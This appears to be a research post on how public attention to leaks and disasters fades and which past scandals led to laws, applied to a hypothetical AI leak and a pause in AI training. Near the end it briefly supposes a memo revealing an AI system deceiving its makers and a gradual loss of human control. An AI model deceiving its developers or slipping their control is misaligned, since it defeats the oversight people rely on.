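An issue can also reach its peak in news coverage without ever becoming a national concern. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, analysed New York Times and Washington Post coverage of genetically modified crops from 1978 to 2004. Coverage peaked after an event that resembles a leak. In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected that StarLink, a modified maize approved only as animal feed, had got into human food. A coalition of campaign groups paid a laboratory to test taco shells, and the test was positive. Bohlen took the result to a Washington Post reporter he had picked from a newspaper database as someone who might be receptive.

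The story appeared on 18 September 2000. Kraft recalled its taco shells four days later, and other food companies followed. StarLink's developer, Aventis, lost an estimated $100 million. In December reporters revealed that the Environmental Protection Agency had known of contamination as early as 1997. The campaigners now had a possible health risk, a recall and an apparent cover-up, but polls showed little or no effect on public attention. Changes in regulation were "incremental at most".

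Nisbet and Huge give two reasons that would apply equally to an AI leak. The story broke during a very close presidential race, and the dispute over the Florida vote count then crowded out any political consequences. Editors also gave it mainly to business and science reporters, who covered it as a matter for industry and regulators, whereas political reporters might have treated it as a scandal. A leak about an AI system could likewise end up on the technology pages. *AI 2027* assumes the opposite and has Congress issue subpoenas almost immediately.

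StarLink also illustrates two things critics think Downs said too little about, which are the competition between issues and the way campaigners and journalists define a problem. Nisbet and Huge draw on the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, who argued that newspapers and legislatures can deal with only so many problems at once, so a new issue usually pushes another one out. On this view, nobody can predict how long an AI story will last from the story alone, because much depends on what else happens that month.

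Other critics say that Downs used too many stages and neglected how new institutions can sustain attention. Holt and Barkemeyer found in 2012 that coverage of climate change had gone through several cycles, while coverage of sustainable development had risen in steps without falling back to its earlier level. Repeated AI incidents could likewise produce several peaks of attention or a stepwise rise, rather than a single rise and fall.

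### Half a day, ten days, many months

The shortest attention spans have been measured on social media. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) tracked the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter in a collection of about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Hashtags' average peak popularity hardly changed, but they rose and fell more steeply.

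Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain this with a model in which topics compete for a limited amount of attention. A topic grows because people copy each other, then loses its appeal as they see more of it, which makes room for newer topics. When everyone produces and consumes posts faster, each topic peaks at about the same level of attention but is over sooner. They found a similar acceleration in Google searches, Reddit comments, cinema tickets and the phrases used in books. They found almost none in Wikipedia traffic or scientific citations, perhaps because people use these to look for knowledge and are less influenced by what is popular.

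Outrage can last longer than twelve hours, because a hashtag can leave the top 50 while people are still using it, and a single scandal can produce several hashtags. Still, the figures suggest that campaigners who rely on social media have very little time before another topic replaces theirs.

Studies of Wikipedia follow interest in a single event for longer. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, examined visits to English and Spanish articles about air crashes. Attention dropped quickly within about a week, and the number of deaths did not affect how fast or how long it dropped. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, a more frightening leak would not necessarily hold attention longer. The pattern may differ for AI, however, because an air crash is usually over in a day, while the system described in a leaked memo may still be running.

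In *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022) compared daily views of English Wikipedia articles for 300 days after earthquakes, air crashes, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people between July 2015 and June 2020. They dropped articles that never reached 1,000 views in a day or peaked five or more days after the event. This left 8,684 deaths of well-known people but only 237 events of the other four kinds, including 43 air crashes and 123 terrorist attacks.

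They divided attention into a fast part and a slow part:

S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

Here S(t) is the number of views t days after the peak, as a share of the views at the peak. C₁ and C₂ set the size of each part, and β and α set how fast each declines. The first part is exponential, so it loses the same fraction every day. The median β was between 0.39 and 0.45 for all five kinds of event, which gives this part a half-life (ln 2 / β) of between 1.5 and 1.8 days.

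The second, slower part follows a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. For terrorist attacks the median α was 0.33. With that value, attention in the slow part halves each time the number of days since the peak grows about eightfold. It would fall by half between day 10 and day 82, and the next halving would take until well into the second year, if the curve held beyond the 300 days of data. The slow part overtook the fast part after 10 or 11 days for every kind of event.

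Igarashi and colleagues interpret the two parts as two groups of readers, one with a passing interest and one with a lasting interest. They did not follow individual readers, so the groups are an assumption. Older formulas fitted nearly as well, and in two of the five categories one of them fitted slightly better. The common pattern of a very fast fall followed by a long tail is more certain than the exact formula.

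News coverage follows a similar pattern. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) averaged 2,362 series of daily mentions after the deaths of public figures. It models the mentions as a burst that fades quickly on top of a constant level of coverage. In the news, the burst dropped below the constant level after 14 days and made up a quarter of all mentions after 31. On Twitter, the same changes took 18 and 36 days. According to the fitted curve, the burst in the news fell to about 5% of its first-day size by the tenth day.

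The constant level in that study comes largely from fame people had built up while alive. AI has a comparable background level because newspapers write about it every day. After a leak, total coverage of AI might look high for months even if hardly anyone still mentioned the leak. To measure attention to the leak, a researcher would have to subtract the coverage that would have appeared anyway.

A new event can also revive attention to an old one. *Memory Remains* (2016) gives an example from March 2015, when a co-pilot deliberately crashed Germanwings Flight 9525, killing 150 people. Views of the Wikipedia article on American Airlines Flight 587, an earlier crash, rose that day and stayed high for several days, although the articles on the two crashes didn't link to each other. If AI incidents work this way, each one would remind people of those before it. A curve fitted only to attention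 after the first leak would then underestimate how long that leak could matter.

### Two rates of forgetting

A separate theory addresses the longer tail of attention. Scholars of collective memory distinguish communicative memory, which people keep alive by talking, from cultural memory, which survives in texts, monuments and institutions. In 2019 Candia and colleagues turned this distinction into a formula with two rates of decay. Igarashi and colleagues report that Candia's team applied the formula to citations of papers and patents and to online attention to songs, films and biographies, over periods of years.

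In this model everyone is talking about the event at the start, and nothing has yet entered cultural memory. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (2020) defines the terms:

- N is the total attention at the start.
- p is the rate at which people stop talking about the event and forget it.
- r is the rate at which attention passes from conversation into cultural memory.
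- q is the rate at which cultural memory fades.

Talk therefore shrinks at the combined rate p + r, because some of it disappears and some passes into records. Cultural memory gains what passes over at rate r and loses attention at rate q. Adding the two gives total attention at time t:

S(t) = N / (p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + re^(−qt)]

The first term in the square brackets describes the fast decline and the second describes the slow one. If r is zero, nothing passes into cultural memory, the second term disappears and attention has a single half-life. For a leak about AI, r would depend on whether people turned the alarm into something lasting, such as a court case, a congressional inquiry, a new organisation or an agency. Downs made a similar point about institutions, though Candia and colleagues applied the formula to songs and patents, not politics.

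A made-up example shows how much the slow term matters. Suppose attention to a leak has a single half-life of 30 days. That is much longer than the day or two for the fast part of Wikipedia views, but public concern may well last longer than the urge to look something up. The share of peak attention left after t days is 2^(−t/30). A quarter remains after 60 days, about 1.6% after six months, and less than a thousandth of one per cent after 17 months. By then, a bill introduced after an October 2027 leak would have lapsed with the old Congress.

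If only 80% of the attention follows this curve and the other 20% has a half-life of two years, the share remaining after t days is 0.8 × 2^(−t/30) + 0.2 × 2^(−t/730). In the two-rate formula, this corresponds to daily rates of about 0.019 for p, 0.0044 for r and 0.00095 for q. About a fifth of the attention that leaves conversation passes into cultural memory, and people forget the rest. In the last column of the table, the slow part is the same but the fast part has a half-life of two days, which is closer to the Wikipedia results.

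| Time since the peak | 30-day half-life only | 80% with a 30-day half-life, 20% with a two-year half-life | 80% with a two-day half-life, 20% with a two-year half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 59% | 19% |
| 60 days | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| 6 months | 1.6% | 18% | 17% |
| 1 year | 0.02% | 14% | 14% |
| 17 months | under 0.001% | 12% | 12% |

With the slow part included, about an eighth of peak attention remains after 17 months. The half-life of the initial alarm matters a lot in the first two months but hardly at all after a year, when the remaining attention depends almost entirely on the size of the slow part and how long it lasts. If the slow part were 5% of the total instead of 20%, only about 3% of peak attention would remain after 17 months.

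The 20% share and the two-year half-life are invented, and nobody can know the real values before a leak. Still, the example suggests that campaigners should worry less about prolonging the first wave of alarm than about turning more of it into something that lasts, unless a decision is only days or weeks away. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee votes within weeks of the leak, when the initial alarm would matter a great deal.

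### What searches and news counts leave out

When attention has fallen to an eighth of its peak, political pressure has not necessarily fallen as far. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015), in *Anthony Downs, "Up and Down with Ecology"*, a review of Downs's article and its influence, distinguish attention from opinion and say that attention shows in how much time and energy people spend thinking about an issue. Counts of searches and news stories reflect attention at best, and cannot show whether the person searching wants a pause, opposes one or has no view.

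This is a particular problem with AI because the same product can be both dangerous and useful. Someone who searched for ChatGPT after OpenAI released it in November 2022 might equally have been worried about it or wanted to try it. Counts of news articles have a similar weakness. Those covering the 2023 open letters on AI risk would include articles that dismissed the warnings. Researchers could search for narrower phrases, such as "pause AI" or the name of the leaked system, but would then miss worried people who used other words.

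The measures also depend on one another. Igarashi and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of Wikipedia readers said the mass media had prompted their visit. A fall in views may therefore mean only that news editors have moved on to another story. But news coverage can rise without a rise in public attention, as it did in the StarLink case.

Search totals count every search equally, but people differ in how much pressure they put on legislators. A million people who each look up Agent-4 once cause a large spike in the data and may never contact a legislator, while a few thousand members of a union or campaign group can phone congressional offices every week for a year without affecting the search figures. A national total also doesn't show where the worried people live. A bill that is four votes short in the Senate needs pressure on particular Republican senators, and more searches from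 California would not provide it.

A fall in searches is therefore weak evidence that legislators feel free to ignore an issue. Calls to their offices, membership of campaign groups and the number of co-sponsors on a bill would come closer to measuring pressure, though a senator can co-sponsor a bill without expecting it to pass.

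## Past leaks and disasters: which ended in binding law

Of eight well-known leaks and disasters, five ended in a federal statute aimed at the problem. The other three ended in a state law, a minor federal provision, or laws in other countries. Most of the federal laws took more than a year to pass, whereas internet searches about a leak would probably collapse within days. Much of the first alarm had gone by the time these laws passed, so something else must have helped the bills pass.

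| Case and date of disclosure | Date of law | Months between | Was a bill ready? | What forced a vote | Who organised for it | Who opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 15 July 1962 | 10 October 1962 | 3 | Yes, since 1961 | Public fear before an election | Senator Kefauver and his staff | Drug makers, pharmacists' bodies |
| Tuskegee syphilis study, 25 July 1972 | 12 July 1974 | 24 | Partly, a 1968 proposal for a commission | Research grants in the same bill | Senator Edward Kennedy | Researchers wary of a permanent regulator |
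| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 24 March 1989 | 18 August 1990 | 17 | Yes, stalled for over a decade | No deadline, but further spills | Coastal states, environmental groups | Oil and shipping companies |
| Snowden's documents, 5 June 2013 | 2 June 2015 | 24 | No, sponsors wrote it afterwards | Expiry of surveillance powers | Civil liberties groups, librarians, booksellers | Senate Republican leaders |
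| SolarWinds hack, 13 December 2020 | 15 March 2022 | 15 | Yes, as published recommendations | Annual spending law | A commission set up by Congress | Firms wary of short reporting deadlines |
| Cambridge Analytica, 17 March 2018 | 28 June 2018, California only | 3 | Yes, a ballot measure | Last day to withdraw the measure | Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer | Internet and telecoms companies |
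| Equifax data breach, 7 September 2017 | 24 May 2018, free credit freezes only | 8 | Yes, several data-security bills | A banking bill with enough votes | Consumer groups | Credit bureaus, business lobbies |
| Facebook documents, 13 September 2021 | No federal law | – | Partly, children's privacy bills | Nothing in the House | Parents' groups | Meta, trade groups, some civil liberties groups |

The five federal laws came a median of 17 months after the leak or disaster that prompted them. A bill responding to an October 2027 leak would have only 14 or 15 months to pass before that Congress ended and the bill lapsed. Only the 1962 drug law came faster than that. The Oil Pollution Act took longer after the Exxon Valdez spill, but it still passed within a single Congress because the tanker ran aground less than three months after that Congress began.

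### Thalidomide: 87 days from story to signature

Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in about 10,000 babies worldwide. In 1960 a company applied to sell it in the United States, but Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept refusing to approve it without better evidence of safety.

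Senator Estes Kefauver was already trying to change the drug laws. He began hearings in 1959 because he thought patients were paying too much and advertisements were misleading them, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). The manufacturers' association responded with a publicity campaign promoting prescriptions as good value, and Higby (2017) describes how pharmacists' organisations and the trade press joined in. Kefauver's 1961 bill would have made companies prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, but it didn't attract enough support for a vote on the Senate floor.

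The government had its own draft. In the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), the lawyer who wrote the health department's drug bills recalled that officials had been considering a similar rule on effectiveness before Kefauver proposed one. They described their ideas at his hearings. Kefauver adopted some of them, then tried hard to stop the department from submitting a rival bill. So by 1962, two groups had already worked out most of the law's content.

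Americans learned in April 1962 that thousands of babies in other countries had been born with defects. That news did not stop Kefauver's opponents in the Senate from gutting his bill a few weeks before mid-July, at a meeting he hadn't known about. Morton Mintz, then a Washington Post reporter, describes these events in Nieman Reports' *Voyages of Discovery Into New Media*.

One of Kefauver's aides then tipped off the Post about Kelsey. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2012) also traces the tip to a congressional staff member, who reached Mintz's editor through another reporter. Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, says Kefauver alerted the press in order to revive his bill. So this focusing event was partly the work of a policy entrepreneur, who found a story in facts that were already public.

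The Post published Mintz's article on 15 July under the headline "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market". Readers learned how close their own country had come to disaster. Seventeen days later, a Senate hearing on the FDA revealed that the company had given doctors more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets as "experimental" supplies while its application was pending. About 20,000 Americans had taken them, and the FDA later linked seventeen births in the United States to the drug.

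President Kennedy warned the public to check their medicine cabinets, and Kefauver's bill came back with new safety provisions drafted by the FDA. Time's *Medicine* (1962) reports that after months of considering rival bills, leaders in both chambers quickly agreed on a compromise because they feared public anguish would turn into indignation. Both chambers passed the compromise unanimously in early October, and Kennedy signed it on the 10th.

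Mintz was judging the importance of his own article, but others agree that the thalidomide scandal helped get the law passed. Time credited national shock over thalidomide, not Kefauver's three-year investigation. The historian who interviewed Ellenbogen thought there would probably have been no law without the scandal. The FDA's *Part III* says that the law came largely from Kefauver's hearings, but that a disaster compelled its passage.

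The law's content is less encouraging for anyone who wants a pause in AI training. Thalidomide raised a question of safety, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the old law, but the main new rule required proof of effectiveness and came from previous years' drafts. Congress also ended the automatic approval of drugs when the FDA failed to object in time. But the law left out most of the measures to increase price competition, Kefauver's original purpose, as *Orphans in the Market* confirms. Drug makers hated those measures most and kept them out even at the height of the outrage. According to Time, the leading companies already met the new standards, so the law cost them little, whereas a halt to training would cost AI companies a great deal.

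The amount of harm doesn't explain why the United States acted before Britain, where doctors had prescribed thalidomide widely and many more children were harmed. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* notes that British officials had already begun to discuss reform when the tragedy became public. But Parliament did not pass the Medicines Act until 1968, and it took effect in 1971. In the meantime, companies voluntarily submitted new drugs to an expert committee, which may have eased some of the pressure for a law. Britain also had no equivalent of Kefauver's bill waiting in the legislature.

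### Snowden: two years and an expiry date

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists thousands of secret documents. The first story revealed a court order that made the phone company Verizon hand over records of who its customers had called, who had called them, when and for how long. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

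Sponsors from both parties introduced the USA FREEDOM Act that autumn to end this bulk collection. They included Jim Sensenbrenner, who had helped write the Patriot Act, as HuffPost notes. The American Booksellers Association's *Senate Passes USA FREEDOM Act by 67–32 Vote* shows that support extended well beyond the usual civil liberties groups, since Section 215 could also reach records of what people read.

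The House passed a weakened version in May 2014. C&RL News' *Washington Hotline* reports that Republican senators filibustered the Senate bill in November and that it died with that Congress. The motion to end debate received 58 votes, two short of the 60 it needed. Seventeen months after the leak, the campaign had no statute, and Republicans had just won control of the Senate.

The next year was different because Section 215 and two smaller powers were due to expire at midnight on 31 May 2015. The sponsors negotiated a new version that civil liberties groups, the intelligence agencies and President Obama could all support. On 7 May a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. The House passed the bill six days later by 338 votes to 88.

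Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, wanted to renew the existing powers unchanged. On the last day before they expired, he tried to get a short extension, by his own account in the Congressional Record (2015), but failed. With hours to go, the Senate voted 77 to 17 to move the House bill forward. Rand Paul, a Republican who thought the bill too weak, then prevented a final vote before midnight (Scanlon, 2015, *Senate Can't Strike a Deal on Patriot Act*). *For the First Time in 14 Years* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2015) reported the next day that the NSA had lost its legal authority to collect Americans' phone records in bulk for the first time since 2001.

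On 2 June McConnell proposed amendments to soften the bill. They failed largely because senators worried that the House would reject any changes and so prolong the lapse. PBS reports that nearly a dozen Republicans voted against him. The Senate then passed the House text 67 to 32, and Obama signed it the same day.

The expiry date mattered because it meant the programme's defenders needed a new law to keep any of the powers. Defenders of a programme can usually win by blocking every bill, but in May 2015 a filibuster would have hurt them. McConnell lost even though he controlled the Senate's agenda.

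His side did gain from the act. Senator Patrick Leahy, one of its sponsors, explained in the Congressional Record (2015) that it restored the lapsed powers in modified form until December 2019 and allowed the old collection to continue for a 180-day transition. Some campaigners opposed the act for this reason. Fight for the Future complained in *Senate Passes USA Freedom Act, Gives Government Back its Legal Tools* (2015) that Congress was reviving surveillance powers that had just expired. After a short extension, these powers lapsed again in March 2020.

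AI companies don't depend on any federal permission that is about to expire, so campaigners for a pause have no equivalent date to wait for. The dispute over preemption could create one. If Congress overrode state AI laws for three years rather than permanently, the companies would have to ask Congress to renew the override, and campaigners could demand something in return.

### Tuskegee, Exxon Valdez and SolarWinds

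The Tuskegee study became public through the kind of leak that *AI 2027* imagines. From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama and left them untreated, even after penicillin became the standard cure. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the agency, objected internally in the 1960s without success. He eventually gave documents to a reporter, and the Associated Press published the story in July 1972.

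The government ended the Tuskegee study by administrative decision within four months of its exposure, but the National Research Act took two years. Kennedy had wanted a permanent federal board to regulate experiments on people, but he settled for a temporary advisory commission and regulations from the health department. The act also secured grants for training scientists, which the Nixon administration had been cutting, so researchers had a reason to want it passed. The act's requirement that institutions review experiments on people has lasted for half a century.

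The Oil Pollution Act broke a deadlock like the one now holding up AI legislation. Congress had argued for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and one of the main disputes was whether federal law should override stricter state rules. After the Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, the supporters of state law won. More tankers spilled oil off other American coasts in 1989 and 1990, which kept the problem in the news and gave more coastal legislators a stake in the bill. Congress passed it unanimously. The act required new tankers to have double hulls but gave owners until 2015 to retire the last of the old ones.

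The SolarWinds hack became public in December 2020 and led to a US law in March 2022. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, which government agencies and large companies used. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm's blog post on preparing AI policy for a crisis, says the law drew heavily on a set of more than 80 recommendations that the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body set up by Congress, had published nine months before the hack became public. A ransomware attack that shut down a major fuel pipeline in May 2021 added to the pressure to legislate. The law's sponsors failed to get it into the defence bill in December 2021 and attached it to a spending law three months later.

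The act requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but only once the responsible agency, CISA, has issued a final rule. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. On that schedule, the requirement would take effect more than five years after the hack. The time from a disclosure to the signing of a law can therefore be much shorter than the time it takes for the law to change anyone's behaviour.

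### Outrage without a federal statute

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. A former employee, Christopher Wylie, was the main source. Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive for two days but has never passed a general privacy law.

California had a privacy law within about three months. Before the scandal broke, Mactaggart had started a campaign to put a privacy measure on the November ballot, and his team collected more than 600,000 signatures. Facebook stopped funding the opposition in April. Mactaggart offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June, the last day he could do so. Companies disliked both options, but the legislature could amend its own law far more easily than one approved by voters. Lawmakers inserted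 the text into an older privacy bill and passed it without opposition on 28 June, and the governor signed it the same day. Voters strengthened the law in 2020 and created an agency to enforce it.

The Equifax breach exposed personal data on about 147 million people, most of whom had never chosen to do business with the company. The chief executive left and several committees held hearings. But less than seven weeks after the disclosure, the Senate voted to repeal a rule that would have made it easier for customers to bring class actions against financial companies. The following May, Congress made credit freezes free in a small part of a law that loosened banking regulation. In 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities under existing laws.

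Frances Haugen copied internal research at Facebook, including findings that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. She testified to a Senate subcommittee three weeks after the first news story about the research appeared. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, and the full Senate passed a package containing it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. House leaders did not bring it to a vote, so it lapsed, and the sponsors had to start again in 2025.

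Haugen also testified in Britain and before the European Parliament. Britain and the EU had both published draft laws on online platforms before her documents appeared, so she at most strengthened the case for them. The EU adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022, and Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023. California passed a law on the design of online services for children in 2022, but a federal judge blocked it a year later because it probably violated free speech rights.

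### Which conditions separate the laws from the failures

Most of the successes had a prepared bill, but the failures had drafts too. Congress had been considering data-security bills since about 2005, and senators introduced a stronger children's privacy bill four months before the Facebook documents appeared. A draft seems to affect what a law contains more than whether it passes. According to gabsherm, the three-page plan that shaped the 2008 bank rescue existed months before the crisis, and the Patriot Act was built on existing surveillance proposals. Both came from inside government, as the SolarWinds recommendations did. Lawmakers might not take up a pause bill written by campaigners as readily unless committee staff already knew and trusted its authors.

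**A deadline or a must-pass bill** better separates the two groups. The surveillance powers were expiring, the California measure had to be withdrawn from the ballot by a certain day, and the SolarWinds provisions passed as part of a spending law. Even the free credit freezes needed to be included in a banking bill. The thalidomide and oil spill laws passed without either advantage, although the thalidomide law came in October 1962, shortly before an election. Supporters of the Kids Online Safety Act tried to add it to year-end spending bills in 2022 and 2024, but congressional leaders left it out both times, so a must-pass bill helps only sponsors who can get their measure into it. An expiring power gives reformers more leverage because its defenders also need a bill to renew it.

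**Organised advocates** can keep working after the public has lost interest, as the Snowden campaign had to do for two years. But the parents who lobbied for the Kids Online Safety Act were persistent and sympathetic, and many had lost children, yet their efforts were not enough to make it law. The 147 million Equifax victims were hardly a community in Birkland's terms, and few had any reason to organise.

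**Divided opponents** helped surveillance reform pass in 2015, when the intelligence agencies accepted a compromise that McConnell rejected. The Option Space, a blog on AI and geopolitics, describes a similar split over the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Industry had resisted regulation for ten years, but by the time governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and supported strict rules. Technology companies also split over the Kids Online Safety Act, which Microsoft and Snap endorsed and Meta did not, but the House leadership, which decides what reaches the floor, still had reservations.

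**Another venue** is the condition that works most clearly when Congress does nothing, but it has limits as a route to a pause in AI training. A company that wants Californian customers has to obey California's privacy law wherever its offices are, but it could avoid a state ban on training by training its models in another state. The state would also have to restrict the sale or use of those models, and a federal law limiting how strict state AI laws can be could block both measures.

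These conditions matter most when they make inaction risky for someone who can block the bill. In 1962 that was any legislator who might have to explain a vote against drug safety that November. In 2015 it was a senator who wanted to keep the surveillance powers, and in California it was a company facing a ballot measure. House leaders risked little by ignoring Haugen's documents three years after the leak. A leak about AI would make inaction risky for a while, but without a deadline legislators could often wait until the risk had fallen.

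### Eight cases chosen by outcome

The five successes among these eight cases can't be used to estimate the odds that a leak leads to a law, because people remember these cases either for their results or because the lack of a result was notorious. A fair sample would include the many disclosures that produced headlines but little or no new law, such as the StarLink maize scandal.

Eight cases are also too few to test the five conditions properly, since conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways. Anyone who knows the outcome can usually find a deadline or a split among opponents that seems to explain it. Critics make the same complaint about Kingdon's streams. Some table entries are also judgements. For example, the 1968 proposal for a commission differed greatly from the National Research Act.

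The Option Space selected cases that varied in how much international cooperation followed. Its list of factors is partly similar, including ready solutions and aligned political interests. It adds clear attribution and existing institutions, with examples such as the two treaties that countries agreed within five months of the Chernobyl accident. However, it describes its findings as a rough map, not a predictive model, and it also used well-documented cases.

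None of the five federal laws halted the development of a technology. They dealt with liability, reporting, surveillance powers, the ethics of experiments and the approval of individual drugs. The 1962 amendments come closest to a pause, since a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, but companies could still invent drugs and test them under supervision. The cases are therefore better evidence about licensing or audit laws than about a general halt to development.

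### Are laws made in a crisis bad laws?

Some scholars would worry if a leak did produce a law quickly. The Yale law professor Roberta Romano made the best-known version of this argument in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). Congress passed the act in July 2002, weeks after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted an enormous accounting fraud and several months after the energy company Enron collapsed. Among other things, the act restricted the consulting work that auditors could do for their clients and required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts.

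Romano compared some of the main provisions with the research available at the time. Most studies suggested that they would do little to improve audits or company performance. Members of Congress barely discussed this evidence because they were under pressure to act before an election, and policy entrepreneurs supplied reforms they had favoured for years. Her criticism applies to the readiness that makes a prepared bill useful, since a proposal may be ready because it is good or because its supporters have been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

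Critics of the 1962 drug law make a related complaint. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls it "knee-jerk legislation" that locked drug development into animal testing, although thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the most commonly used laboratory animals. Tantibanchachai reports that approvals of new single drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the law to 15.7 a year in the following decade. Patients may have lost useful medicines, or companies may have stopped selling useless ones, but the figures alone can't show which, or whether the fall had other causes.

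The charge of panic applies to only part of the 1962 law. Kefauver and the health department had worked on the effectiveness rule for years before Mintz's article, and the rule has lasted more than six decades. Safety provisions drafted after the scandal received much less scrutiny. This suggests that an AI pause bill would be less open to Romano's criticism if it had been through hearings before a leak, even if it passed quickly afterward.

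John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replies more broadly that in normal times a small industry with a lot at stake is better organised than the millions of people it might harm, and can block or weaken almost any reform. A crisis is one of the few occasions when the larger group pays attention. In his view, if legislators waited for calm, the industry would be back in control and they would probably pass no law instead of a better one. Other defenders of Sarbanes-Oxley add that later research found benefits as well as costs, though both have been hard to measure.

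Both sides can point to real cases, and which error is worse depends on the danger. An unnecessary rule about auditors wastes money until someone repeals it. A mistaken pause might do far more harm through lost medical and economic benefits, while failing to impose a justified one could do harm that is impossible to undo. Romano later proposed a compromise in which financial laws would expire after a few years unless Congress reviewed and renewed them. Applied to a pause, that rule would limit the damage from a hasty decision, but it would also help the companies, which would only have to block one renewal bill, possibly several years after the leak.

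## Statistical studies of events, news coverage and lawmaking

A case history can show that a law followed a news story, but not what legislators would have done without the story. The thalidomide coverage probably helped the 1962 drug law pass, but the campaign for the law had also produced the coverage. Severe disasters such as huge oil spills raise a similar difficulty, because they attract reporters but also give legislators reasons to act regardless of the coverage.

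Researchers can draw stronger conclusions when they have many events and chance determines which ones get attention or where they happen. If large disasters are as likely as small ones to fall on busy news days, researchers can compare the government's responses to disasters on busy and quiet news days and treat the difference as the effect of coverage.

### Disasters that competed with the Olympics

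In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people in India on the day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. The American ambassador declared that storm a disaster two days later, and its victims received relief. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tested whether the same pattern held for 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002.

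They studied a small, quick decision. For most of that period, an ambassador could release up to $25,000 by declaring a disaster, and officials then decided whether to send more. The government sent relief to about 20% of the disasters, and the networks' evening news covered about 10%.

Eisensee and Strömberg used two measures of competing news. One was whether the Olympic Games were on in the days after a disaster. The other, which they called news pressure, was the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast spent on its top three items, averaged over the following 40 days. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, those items took up 16 and a half minutes. Competing news of this kind doesn't affect how severe a foreign disaster is, and in their data, disasters in busy periods were about as severe as the rest. If relief still fell when there was more competing news, the most likely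 reason was that the disaster got less coverage. Economists call a chance influence like this an instrumental variable.

An extra 2.4 minutes spent on the top three news items reduced a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. If busy news affects relief only by displacing coverage, about three of every four disasters that lost coverage also lost relief they would otherwise have received. The Olympics reduced the chance of coverage by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6. A disaster during the Games needed three times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day.

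Using both measures, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points, but the margin of error is wide and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 20. The estimate applies only to disasters that the networks would cover in a quiet week and skip in a busy one. It doesn't apply to a disaster like the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, which was certain to bring relief whatever the networks showed. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg put the average effect at no more than about 16 points.

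A memo about an AI system deceiving its makers would probably make the news in almost any week, so the larger estimate is more relevant to minor disclosures, such as a worrying test result deep in a company's safety report. A company publishing such a result can choose a crowded news day, while a whistleblower or newspaper can choose a quiet one.

A huge story might distract officials as well as reporters. This is less of a problem with the Olympics, and the effect of the Games was just as strong without the four that had caused political disputes. Leaving out the busiest third of each year also gave a similar but less precise estimate of the effect of coverage.

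The data don't show why coverage mattered. Ambassadors may have expected good publicity, taken the news as a sign of public concern, or responded to lobbying by people who had seen it. The reason matters for an AI leak because, if officials respond only to coverage, the pressure would end when the coverage does. Of the disasters that made the evening news, 85% did so on only one day, which is enough time for an ambassador to declare a disaster but not for Congress to pass a statute.

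Eisensee and Strömberg found that the networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. This is the opposite of the "disaster fatigue" the researchers had looked for. A second AI incident soon after a leak might therefore get more coverage than it would have alone, although three days is a short interval and natural disasters differ from AI incidents.

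Coverage depended heavily on the type of disaster. A food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of being covered. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar imbalance in 135 million articles from 466 news sources, which covered earthquakes, accidents and wildfires heavily and floods and droughts less. A sudden AI accident would probably get far more attention than a gradual loss of human control, even if the loss of control did more harm.

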